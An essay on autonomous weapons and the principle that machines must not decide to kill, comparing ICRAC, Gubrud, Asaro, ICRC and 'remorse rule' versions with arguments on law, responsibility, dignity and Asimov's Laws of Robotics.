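# Autonomous weapons and the rule that machines must not decide to kill: versions, loopholes and enforcement

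## What autonomous weapons are, and the rule against machines deciding to kill

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human. Some have been in service for decades. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft, on a ship in 1980, and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts more than twenty other states that have since adopted it. During an engagement, the gun searches for a target, tracks it, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without input from its operator. People object mainly to machines that attack people, or vehicles with people in them, rather than to those that shoot down missiles.

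Many of the objectors hold to the rule that a machine should never decide to kill a human being. A kill decision here means a judgement to attack a particular person, or anyone who fits a description, with lethal force. Philosophers, campaigners, diplomats and the Red Cross have all written the rule down, rarely in the same words. One version, the remorse rule, would reserve kill decisions for beings capable of remorse. Other versions ban a type of weapon without mentioning decisions.

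### One attack, step by step

Military planners divide an attack into a series of steps called the targeting cycle. In one common version, the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses this version to classify weapons. Suppose an army sends a drone to search a valley for enemy armoured vehicles.

A good deal of the deciding happens before take-off. Someone senior has ruled that enemy armour is a fair target in this campaign. A commander picks the valley and the hours. An operator loads a target profile, meaning the set of sensor readings (a shape, a heat pattern, a radar return) that the software will treat as a target. After launch the cycle goes like this:

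1. **Find.** The drone's camera picks up an object on a road. A person watching the video could flag it, or the software could.
2. **Fix.** Someone or something has to establish where the object is and what it is: a tank, a tractor, an ambulance. A human can check the image here, if there is a link and time to look.
3. **Track.** The drone follows the vehicle as it moves. A human could steer, but Lundgren and Wood think it much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a human has identified than for a machine to find the target and hand the tracking to a human.
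4. **Target.** One vehicle out of several becomes the target, and someone weighs who else is nearby and whether to attack at all. If the vehicle has a crew, this is the kill decision.
5. **Engage.** The drone fires. A human may have to approve first, or may have a few seconds in which to call the attack off, or may have no radio link.
6. **Assess.** Did the attack work, and should the drone strike again? If it simply moves on to the next vehicle, the cycle restarts with nobody in it.

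With a remotely piloted drone, a person makes the calls at "fix", "target" and "engage". With an autonomous weapon, software makes them.

Humans have still done some of the selecting. In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, selection narrows the possible targets in stages. Political leaders define which classes of target are open to attack, intelligence staff propose candidates, reviewers check that each one is lawful, commanders rank them, and the crew at the scene must still positively identify the object before firing. Sari expects autonomous weapons, for the foreseeable future, to take over only the last part of this process, where software matches sensor readings against a profile that humans wrote. Defenders of the weapons can therefore reply that a human did decide, but earlier, and about a category of target rather than one vehicle and its crew.

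Software can also be part of the cycle without being a weapon. A decision-support system recommends targets, and a human formally decides whether to attack them. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, pointed out that the parts of an autonomous weapon can be in different places. For example, a computer anywhere in the world could take images from a surveillance drone and direct a missile launched from a third location. Removing the person who approves the recommendations and connecting the output to a launcher would therefore make a decision-support system part of an autonomous weapon.

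### In, on and out of the loop

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sets out the usual terms for the human's role in an attack. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only on a human's command. With a human *on the loop*, it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it needs no human input.

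Human Rights Watch counted even a nominally supervised weapon as "fully autonomous" if the oversight was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Supervisors may have too little time to intervene. The robotic-warfare specialist Peter W. Singer wrote that the operator of the C-RAM, a land-based relative of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, has half a second to veto a shot, and that few operators are willing to overrule the machine. Germany's Mantis system can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. Operators may also never use a working override because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

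The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, sends its operator a recommendation and waits for a command, so under the 2012 definitions a human is in the loop. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), classifies the same system as out of the loop because humans are so much worse than the machine at monitoring and reacting. *Warfare* also considers whether an off switch puts a human on the loop when a sentry gun fires at anything moving in its zone, and concludes that "on" and "out of" the loop differ by degree. A weapon's category can also depend on a setting. South Korea tested a border robot, the SGR-1, that could not fire without a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

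The US government uses "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) observed. So saying that "there is a human on the loop" means little unless we know how many seconds that human has to respond and what is on the screen.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war, including whom and what an army may attack. The principle of distinction requires the parties to tell military targets from civilians and attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify the target.

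In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that no robot could follow these rules, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires reading intentions. Its *Making the Case* (2016) extended the argument to proportionality, which is judged by whether a reasonable commander would have launched the attack. It argued that no programmer can foresee every situation in which a weapon would have to apply that test.

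In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) published without endorsing, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued for a ban but thought that machines' inaccuracy was the wrong reason for it. Soldiers also misjudge figures in smoke and under fire, and a robot that could recognise armed people might well spare more bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on a house. If accuracy were the only problem, the remedy would be to regulate the weapons and wait until they were good enough. He has a point, because a permanent rule cannot rest on flaws that may be fixed. Sari describes machine-learning systems that now process several streams of data at once and recognise targets in changing surroundings.

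It might rest on when the law requires a judgement. Human Rights Watch insisted that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack, because proportionality depends on conditions at the moment of the strike. Sari reaches a related result from the duty to verify, which applies to the actual person or object under attack. When the drone leaves for the valley, nobody yet knows which vehicle that will be, so the operator cannot have finished verifying it. The operator cannot judge proportionality yet either, because that requires a verified target. Sari's argument weakens the claim that a commander can settle everything at launch, but he does not conclude that the weapons are unlawful, and he goes on to ask which parts of the checking a machine may do.

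The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A tank does not change status this way. People change status faster than buses do, by surrendering or being wounded. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of international humanitarian law, submitted the paper and finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a serious risk of breaking that law.

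The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. In 2012, Human Rights Watch read the clause as prohibiting weapons that offend the public conscience, but by 2016 it claimed only that lawyers must take conscience into account. Critics see the clause only as a fallback for gaps in the law, which they think are rare. After an expert meeting in August 2017, the ICRC treated the clause as the source of the basic ethical question of whether humanity and public conscience can allow machines to make life-and-death decisions.

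### How people have worded the rule

ICRAC's four founders, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow, wrote an early version of the rule in Sheffield in September 2009. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) tentatively calls for an international discussion and lists things it should consider. One item combines the prohibition of "armed autonomous unmanned systems" with the sentence that became famous, "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The founders evidently took these for one idea, but the first would ban a kind of weapon whatever it shoots at, while the second would ban a kind of decision whatever the hardware.

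A workshop in Berlin in October 2010 went further, though only by majority vote and with open disagreement about the ethics. The ICRAC Berlin Statement holds that no machine may "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force in war, and that at least one human must be personally responsible each time. A footnote says the principle should cover decisions to kill, to injure or incapacitate, to start combat between military units, and to start a war. It allows for exceptions where automation has long been customary or where there is a compelling case for using it to protect human life from an immediate threat.

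Gubrud, who had presented the first version of that statement, later set out his own Principle of Human Control, under which only a human may decide to start violence. The principle covers force that does not kill, and it covers attacks on machines because he did not want robots fighting each other as proxies in human quarrels. A machine that narrows the options also counts as determining the outcome, so the principle would cover some decision-support systems. It also bars commanders from approving in advance whatever a weapon does within a given area and period, which Gubrud calls a pretence of responsibility. But he too makes an exception, for guns like the Phalanx that defend an inhabited place against incoming weapons, provided they stay switched off until an attack comes and a human supervises them throughout.

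Asaro argues that the authority to start using lethal force "cannot be legitimately delegated to an automated process", and that humans have a duty to judge the legitimacy of killing "in each and every case". He applies this to police, border guards and prisons as well as armies. He also thinks the requirement is already implicit in humanitarian and human rights law, whereas Gubrud insists that it is a new principle, invented for a new threat.

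Another approach is to demand meaningful human control, so that a human has enough information, time and power over an attack to be answerable for it. Article 36, a British disarmament group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, and Human Rights Watch soon described the weapons it opposed as ones that attack "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". Nobody has settled how much control is meaningful. Lundgren and Wood cite the scholar Heather Roff, who calls the early phrase a "political concept" meant to get states to a negotiating table. If so, the vagueness was useful then, but it is less useful in a treaty. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that the UN's expert group on these weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), at least lists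 what control might consist of: limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and a way to switch the weapon off. The older phrase still appears in the title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose target profile represents a person and limiting all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

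In a variation on the example of the drone over the valley, the only change is that the enemy's armoured vehicles are robots, with nobody inside or nearby. The drone finds and destroys them on its own.

| Wording | What it forbids | Does it forbid this drone? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2009, before the semicolon | A kind of weapon | Yes |
| ICRAC, 2009, after the semicolon | A machine's decision to kill people | No |
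| ICRAC, Berlin, 2010 | A machine's control of force in war | Yes on the main text; arguable on the footnote |
| Gubrud | Any violence that no human decided on | Yes |
| Asaro | Handing a machine the authority to use lethal force | Probably not, as no life is at stake |
| Meaningful human control | An attack without enough human control | Depends on the limits set beforehand |
| ICRC, 2026 | Target profiles that represent people; targets not military by nature | No |

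The drone is harmless to people if the tank it attacks is empty, but Gubrud is worried about escalation. He fears that opposing systems will react to each other faster than people can follow and start a fight that no human chose. On that view, an attack on an empty tank could start a war as easily as any other attack.

Gubrud also raised a harder case against his own side, in which a guided missile is given the ability to recognise people near its target and abort. Humanitarian law would seem to favour the change, since it can only reduce the number of people the missile kills. But a machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill in the last instant of flight, too late for any human to step in, so a strict ban on such decisions would rule out the safer missile.

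### Four disputed words

This disagreement is partly about ethics and partly about vocabulary. In their draft of November 2026, Lundgren and Wood blame repeated quarrels over definitions for part of the slow progress at the UN.

Whether a weapon is lethal depends largely on how people use it, since a household hammer can kill and high explosive can hit an empty bunker. States argued over the word "lethal" in 2025, and according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair tried to keep it by attaching a definition. He later removed the definition. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 says only that a weapon can still count as lethal even if someone can use it without loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that a test based on what a weapon can do covers too much, since an interceptor that shoots only at objects can kill people with falling debris. They would ask whether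 a weapon's makers designed it to be lethal. That test would exclude such interceptors, but it relies heavily on what manufacturers say their products are for.

Philosophers use "autonomous" for agents capable of genuine choice, while engineers use it for any system that carries out a task without direct supervision. Governments can exploit this difference. In its 2017 doctrine, Britain reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that hardly any machine of the time would have met. It then declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Britain has since softened the definition.

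The word "select" causes trouble partly because it is so broad. Lundgren and Wood show that "a system that can select and engage targets" describes a landmine, a trained combat dog, and a propaganda chatbot that picks out users and posts messages at them. They would limit the term to machine-based weapons and add further detail for each purpose, such as whether the target is a person or an object. Sari finds a different ambiguity. The operator selects a category and the machine selects an instance of it, so a government could say that the human did the selecting and that its weapon is therefore not autonomous. The UN group tried to prevent this. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, when the chair restored the verb "identify" alongside "select" and "engage", he added a clause to address fears of a narrower definition. Under that clause, a system still counts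 as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of the target.

The rule's verb, "decide", is also disputed. Lundgren and Wood think it should be settled that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law. Taken literally, this would make ICRAC's famous sentence impossible to violate, because no machine could make the decision it forbids. Campaigners can answer that by "decide" they mean that software, rather than a human, determines which person dies. Asaro's wording avoids the problem because it condemns the human act of giving a machine the authority or the capability to start killing without a human judgement that the killing is legitimate.

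## The proposal that only a being capable of remorse may decide to kill

Anyone who objects to giving a machine the authority to kill has to explain what the machine lacks. One answer is remorse, the pain of recognising that you have wronged somebody. Under the remorse rule, only a being capable of remorse may decide to kill.

The proposal has no standard text or recognised author. ICRAC and most other campaigners would bar all machines from deciding to kill, and don't mention remorse. The nearest official wording comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes the committee's comment that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. The committee recommended that nobody develop or use such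 weapons without first establishing that they respect that right. This wording refers to compassion, which is similar to remorse but not the same, and the recommendation would allow weapons that pass the legal test.

Read literally, the remorse rule sets only a minimum, and a person capable of remorse must still obey international humanitarian law. It requires only the capacity for remorse, so a soldier who lawfully shoots an attacker and feels nothing afterwards has not broken it. The rule does not mention machines, so it could exclude some humans and, in principle, admit some machines. A plain ban on machine decisions would do neither. Unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which govern how robots behave, the remorse rule governs whom people may put in charge.

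Remorse comes after the killing, when it can no longer help the victim, so it is unclear why the killer should have to be capable of it. Critics of autonomous weapons have offered reasons to do with restraint, blame and dignity, although they were arguing against such weapons in general and not for this rule.

### Restraint before the act

A soldier aiming at a person knows what pain is like and can imagine that person's pain. The soldier can also imagine living with a terrible mistake. Either thought may make the soldier hesitate, and then look again, shout a warning or decide to take a prisoner. The argument is that a machine has no such thoughts, so it will kill some people whom a human would have spared.

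Human Rights Watch argued in a 2018 report on the Martens Clause that people who feel compassion try to limit the harm they do, and would rather capture an enemy than wound him and rather wound him than kill him. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, a guest post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, calls emotions "an important check on violence". She cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks soldiers should always feel deep inhibitions about attacking non-combatants. Neither writer rests the case on remorse, but someone who could never feel it has one less reason to hesitate.

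The most thorough reply is Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Heller, a professor of international law who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, thinks that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps his temper. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful. Wilson concedes that soldiers commit revenge killings and calculated cruelty, but she argues that removing humans would not solve the problem, partly because AI systems are also hard to predict.

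Heller also doubts that soldiers often have the chance to act on compassion. A bombardier at 25,000 feet cannot look anyone in the eye, and a drone operator sees little more than smudges moving on a screen. Compassion cannot prevent a killing that the soldier believes is right, such as when the soldier mistakes a civilian for a combatant. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that puts the share in Afghanistan at 50 per cent. The capacity for compassion has also failed to prevent many deliberate killings. Heller points to a monitoring project's list of 20 conflicts, each with more than 1,000 civilian deaths a year from intentional attacks.

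These figures make a weaker case for machines than they seem to. Nobody counts the people whom soldiers decided not to shoot, so we cannot weigh the massacres against the killings that soldiers' restraint prevented. A government that orders its soldiers to massacre civilians could also order its engineers to write a target profile for the purpose. Heller answers that engineers could lock the basic rules of humanitarian law into a weapon so that no commander could override them, and that a machine would then refuse an illegal order more reliably than most soldiers do. But this would work only if the army wanted such a lock. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, disputes the idea that removing emotion makes war gentler. It revives the fear of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders that handing human work to machines would make killing more dispassionate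 and so lead to more of it.

Scholars also disagree about whether mercy is good in war. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had forgotten that he was exposed to their fire. They argued about whether to shoot him, then scared him off. Their sergeant was displeased because the man's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. The philosopher Michael Walzer told the story as an example of compassion, but Heller sides with the sergeant and adds that the German may have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews.

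He may have, or he may have surrendered the next week. The soldiers could not know, and the law allowed them to kill him but did not require it. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* locates the value of mercy in a human's ability to decline to kill when killing is permissible. A machine that followed the law perfectly would have shot him, unless someone had programmed it to spare soldiers who were enjoying the weather.

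### Did most riflemen refuse to fire?

The evidence on how often soldiers hold back from killing is poor. Human Rights Watch relied on a retired US Army Ranger who had studied killing in combat and described a resistance so strong that many soldiers would die before overcoming it.

The older, famous statistic comes from S.L.A. Marshall, who worked in the US Army's historical section during the Second World War and published *Men Against Fire* in 1947. According to American Heritage, he claimed that no more than a fifth of the American infantrymen in any battle, and generally as few as 15 per cent, had ever fired at the enemy. He said he had questioned some 400 companies of about 125 men each, straight after they had fought.

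Roger Spiller, a historian at the Army's staff college, went through Marshall's records and could not find support for this. According to the History News Network, he wrote that the systematic data "appears to have been an invention". HistoryNet adds that none of Marshall's notes record him asking a soldier whether he had fired his weapon. Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in the war, called the claims absurd. A wartime colleague defended Marshall in a letter printed in American Heritage's *US Infantrymen Under Fire*, insisting that the two of them had often discussed the question and that many American soldiers were not aggressive, but he attributed the statistics to Marshall alone.

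The ratio should not count as evidence in this debate. Even if it were accurate, we would not know why the men held their fire, since a rifleman may be terrified, have nothing to aim at, or not want to give away his position. Heller cites a figure of about 90 per cent of soldiers firing in the Vietnam War, which he attributes to training and the instinct to survive. If both figures were right, the US Army would have trained away most of the resistance to killing within a generation, which would weaken the case for relying on that resistance to protect people.

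So some good anecdotes support the restraint argument, but no measurements do. The argument also depends on results, because someone who cared only about restraint would have to prefer autonomous weapons if they one day killed fewer innocent people than soldiers do.

### Someone to blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) starts from the claim that fighting a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the people killed in it. He thinks we owe this to our enemies, because otherwise we treat them like vermin, and to their families, who are entitled to know who killed them and why.

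He then imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Perhaps it does so because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or because it wants revenge for robot comrades. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime.

If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target, the programmers or the commanding officer might be put on trial. The programmers have a defence if they warned the buyers that this could happen. They have a better one if the system learns from experience, because they may then be unable to predict or control its choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a more natural candidate, since an artillery officer who knows that some shells go astray is still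 responsible for firing them. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish the officer for its choice.

The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. We could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and on Sparrow's account punishment has to make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or sending electric shocks through its damage sensors would count only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us as a person's suffering does. So nobody can fairly take the blame, a problem known as the responsibility gap, and Sparrow concludes that sending such machines to war would be wrong. His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to bear the blame themselves.

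Remorse plays little part in Sparrow's argument. He mentions it as something that *we* might feel towards the machine if we had punished it and it turned out to be innocent. He requires the machine to be capable of suffering, but a ruthless killer who dreads prison meets that requirement without feeling any remorse. Sparrow comes closer to the rule when he says that we cannot properly punish children because they do not grasp the connection between the punishment and the crime. Someone could derive a requirement of remorse from this by adding the premise that punishment ought to bring offenders to see that they did wrong, but Sparrow does not supply that premise.

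The gap also exists only for machines that truly make their own choices. In 2007 Sparrow thought that the weapons then in service were like any other long-range weapon that may go wrong, and that their users were responsible for them. Heller goes further and, like Lundgren and Wood, denies that an autonomous weapon decides anything. In his view, the person who determined what it would attack decided to kill.

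Heller's argument is a problem for the remorse rule in general, not only for Sparrow. If he is right, every autonomous weapon already complies, because a programmer or an officer with an ordinary conscience makes the decision to kill. The ICRC objects, much as Sari does, that whoever activates such a weapon does not yet know what it will attack. Heller replies that armies have fought this way for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, goes after any submarine in range, and soldiers lay down barrage fire on an area without aiming at anyone in particular. His examples show that states tolerate decisions to kill that don't specify a particular target. But a torpedo hunting submarines can go wrong in far fewer ways than software looking for fighters in a town.

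Heller has another reply, which does not depend on what "decide" means. Human soldiers also commit crimes for which no one ever answers, so a gap in accountability counts against machines only if it is wider than the existing one. He sees no such difference, because anyone who uses a weapon knowing that it will probably commit a war crime is answerable for that, whatever a court could later prove. Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers and police officers violate rights, sometimes egregiously, but adds that they can understand and face the consequences. Heller's reply does not answer Sparrow on at least one point, because Sparrow's argument concerns what we owe the dead, and an army does not meet that obligation by showing that it already fails to meet it elsewhere.

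### What killing without feeling does to the victim

Many people would object to machines deciding to kill even if the machines made no mistakes, and the dignity argument tries to explain why. It holds that every person has a worth that does not depend on their usefulness, and that a killer degrades the victim unless the killer understands what is being taken. On this view, a machine cannot understand this, so it wrongs even a soldier whom it kills lawfully and cleanly. According to Human Rights Watch, Christof Heyns, formerly the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told diplomats that people would become "zeros and ones" in the sights of such weapons. By 2025 Human Rights Watch was saying explicitly, in a passage quoted by the news site Common Dreams, that its concerns about dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

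On this view, remorse is a kind of evidence. If a killer is incapable of minding that it has wrongly killed someone, that incapacity shows that it did not understand, when it fired, that the person mattered.

Heller thinks the argument describes a kind of combat that rarely happens. In a firefight, most soldiers want to survive and do not contemplate the value of life. The people killed by a bomb from a B-52 are as faceless to the crew as any machine's victims. So are the people killed in what the US calls signature strikes, in which drone crews attack groups of men who fit a pattern of behaviour but whose names the crews do not know. One drone pilot said he had expected killing to change his life and found it was like squashing an ant. Several studies have found much less post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat.

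He also asks what the victim would want. A victim hit from far away cannot tell whether a human or a computer fired, and one who can tell might still prefer the machine. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that a human killer adds to the horror, because the victim knows that this person could take pity and will not. The lawyer Jens David Ohlin points out that a machine does not kill out of racial or religious hatred. A bullet through the heart from an accurate robot may also be a better death than a bayonet.

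The comparisons with existing weapons are strong, though a critic of autonomous weapons could reply that perhaps signature strikes are also degrading and we have got used to them. Anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that autonomous weapons are a special evil, and has to object to much of modern warfare.

Sparrow is sympathetic to the argument, but he says in *Robots and respect* (2016) that its strongest form works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely the means by which an officer kills, then whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Customs for handling the dead are also conventions, yet an army that dumped enemy bodies on a rubbish heap would be insulting the dead. But conventions change, and this one may change if armies use the weapons for long enough. Sparrow also grants that if the weapons killed fewer non-combatants than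 human troops do, there would be a strong case for using them whatever the other objections. Anyone who still objects to the weapons even then has to decide whether dying by a machine's decision is worse than dying by mistake, and Heller thinks that nobody can refute such a person.

### Having a conscience and using it

A bombardier at 25,000 feet is presumably capable of remorse but may not use that capacity during the flight. It is unclear whether the capacity alone satisfies the rule.

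If the capacity for remorse is enough, an officer who glances at a map and releases a hundred drones over a city meets the requirement. This satisfies the argument about blame, since a court can hold the officer responsible afterwards. It does not satisfy the arguments about conscience and recognition, because conscience cannot restrain people from a killing they do not know is about to happen, and a victim receives no recognition from someone who never considered them.

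If the rule required the decider to feel the weight of each death, most killing in modern war would break it, including killing by terrified riflemen at close range. Supporters of the rule rarely mean to ban such killing. A more workable version would require that the decider have the opportunity to use the capacity for remorse. Whoever decides must know enough about the particular target, and have enough time, for conscience to affect what happens. This is close to meaningful human control, with the added requirement that the human have a conscience.

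The proposal would be hard to maintain in practice. Sparrow expected that a human who had to approve each attack would eventually become a handicap, because combat would get too fast and enemies would jam the radio link. He also described a fighter pilot who sees the battle as icons, after a computer has judged which of them are hostile. The pilot has a conscience and pulls the trigger, but if the icons are wrong, the pilot has made the decision using false information.

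### Who would qualify?

Some humans seem incapable of remorse, a trait that psychiatrists associate with psychopathy. The remorse rule would bar such a person from deciding to kill, however carefully he followed the law. Sparrow's test would allow him to decide, since he can suffer and we can punish him. Most people who say that machines must not decide to kill have never proposed screening officers for remorse, and an officer who knew what the examiners wanted to hear could easily fake it. Someone who would let the remorseless officer decide but not the remorseless machine must have another reason for excluding the machine, such as its lack of accountability or simply that it isn't human.

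The rule permits a decent person to decide to kill, and she may kill the wrong man and never forgive herself. Her remorse would neither excuse the killing nor help the dead man. MacIntosh, whom Heller quotes, thinks most people would choose a good robot that would not kill the innocent over a bad human who would. They probably would, if those were the options. Remorse can help afterwards, because a remorseful killer may own up, tell the family what happened, and be slower to fire next time. This is worth something to relatives who want to know who did it and why, but it does not settle how many wrongful deaths to accept for the sake of having a killer who can feel remorse.

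The rule is unclear when a committee decides, because only its members can feel remorse. Military targeting often works like a committee, and spreads the selection over so many people that none of them need feel that he made the decision. Critics of autonomous weapons call the resulting difficulty with blame the problem of "many hands", but it is just as much a problem for targeting boards made up of humans. The rule could require every voting member to be capable of remorse, or only one. If one is enough, software could hold all the other seats. The stricter version prevents this, but it doesn't cover software that only advises, and each member may still assume that someone else has worried about the decision. It would be better to require a named person to make the final decision, in the spirit of ICRAC's Berlin Statement.

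The remorse rule differs most clearly from a ban on machines in the case of a machine that came to feel remorse, because the rule would let that machine decide to kill. Sparrow does not believe that machines will ever feel remorse, but he describes what would follow if they did. A machine that we could properly punish would have to be a moral person, with its own claims on us. Sending it to war would no longer spare our side any deaths, because "our machines would have become our soldiers", so an army that wanted expendable weapons would have no reason to build it.

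A manufacturer would have a reason to build something that looked like remorse. A program can apologise, and it can store a number that goes up after each mistake, as in the roboticist Ronald Arkin's programmed measure of guilt. Neither shows that the machine minds what it has done. Sparrow requires a machine to have inner states as complex as ours and to express them in a way that convinces us they are real, but a manufacturer could work on the expression alone. The rule also does not address a machine whose makers can turn its remorse down before a difficult mission. Supporters who want to keep humans in charge should propose a rule that requires a human rather than a being capable of remorse.

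### Soldiers who might refuse

Another reason for keeping people in armies has more to do with politics than with feelings. In his talk *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, the novelist Daniel Suarez (2013) argues that in 1400 the best weapons were so expensive that a few people could own them and dominate everyone else. Gunpowder made the size of an army matter more, so rulers needed many of their subjects to fight and had to share power with them. Autonomous weapons need very few people, so they could put power back into a few hands and reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy". Suarez adds that a repressive government could identify the organisers of a protest movement from their communications and have machines kill them early on.

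*Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 post on the web forum LessWrong about Suarez's talk, added a point about disobedience, which Suarez had not discussed. Soldiers can revolt, so a would-be tyrant has to persuade them, whereas drones obey. The post called it unthinkable that American soldiers would suddenly agree one evening to murder everyone who opposed some tyrant, but not at all unthinkable that a drone army would do it.

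One commenter replied that soldiers also disobey by committing atrocities that nobody ordered. A drone will not torture a prisoner out of boredom or cut off ears for trophies, and its owners can keep a log of every step of its decisions. Another answered that soldiers do such things to people they regard as the enemy, and would find it harder to do them to their own countrymen. A third was less hopeful about human restraint, and claimed that 97 per cent of the men in one German police battalion under Hitler had been willing to shoot civilians.

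The most practical objection was that a robot army still depends on people to fuel, arm and launch the drones, and any of them can refuse. According to figures quoted in the discussion, an F-16 fighter needed 100 support staff, a Predator drone 168 and a Reaper 180. Another participant pointed out that this comparison makes the objection look stronger than it is, because a drone stays in the air several times longer and so needs fewer staff per hour of flight. Maintenance may also need fewer people in future, but for now a tyrant would still need the mechanics to cooperate.

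Soldiers have often obeyed, so the chance that they will refuse is a modest safeguard. But a tyrant has a problem even if only some of them refuse, and he has to worry beforehand about how many will. Heller's answer, a weapon with legal limits locked into it, helps less here than on the battlefield, because the tyrant controls the factories and can order the limits removed.

In this argument, a ruler's need for many people's cooperation is what protects the population. The remorse rule would not guarantee that protection, because a dictator capable of remorse could comply with it by personally approving every strike by an army of drones.

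## Asimov's Laws of Robotics compared with the rule

An army of Isaac Asimov's robots would be useless to that dictator, because they refuse any order to hurt a person. Asimov, an American science fiction writer, gave his fictional robots built-in rules called the Laws of Robotics. The remorse rule resembles these laws but differs from them on most weapons.

### The Laws and the stories

Asimov began writing about robots in 1940. He was bored with the plot in which a robot destroys its creator, and Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes him as wanting "machines designed by engineers" instead. SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* traces how the rules reached print. Asimov credited them to his editor, John W. Campbell, after a conversation in December 1940, though Campbell thought they were already implicit in the early stories. The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" (May 1941),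 and all three appeared in "Runaround" (March 1942). In substance they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Under Asimov's Laws, a robot would walk into a furnace if a human told it to, but it would not push someone else in. The fictional engineers build the Laws into each robot's brain, so a robot cannot knowingly break them. A robot can still get stuck between two Laws, as in "Runaround", where a robot with a weak order to approach something dangerous and an unusually strong Third Law circles the danger at the distance where the two cancel out.

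Asimov later added a law that overrides these three. "The Evitable Conflict" (June 1950) has huge computers that do slight harm to a few people for the good of everyone else. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), he spelled out the principle as the Zeroth Law: a robot may not harm humanity or, by doing nothing, allow humanity to come to harm. A telepathic robot called Giskard relies on it when he alters the mind of a man who is plotting to make the Earth's surface radioactive within years. Giskard then lets the man's accomplice carry out a slower version of the plot, because he thinks humanity will do better if it has to leave the Earth. The strain of having harmed a human on an uncertain prediction destroys his brain.

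### Where the Laws and the remorse rule differ

Asimov's Laws bind robots, whereas the remorse rule binds people. If the remorse rule were law, a court could try a general who handed kill decisions to software, but a robot that breaks the First Law has malfunctioned, and its owners can only repair or scrap it. Like Asimov's Laws, the ethical governor, a research program meant to stop a robot from making unlawful attacks, constrains the machine. Robin Murphy and David Woods shifted the duty to people in their own three laws of 2009, which appear in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI*. Their first law forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the human and robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

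The First Law forbids harm to anyone. A character in one of the stories that Clarke quotes says, "A robot may not judge whether a human being deserves death." The law therefore leaves no room for the principle of distinction. Clarke points out that a robot might even have to restrain someone acting in self-defence to keep the attacker from getting hurt. The remorse rule allows harm if someone with a conscience decides on it.

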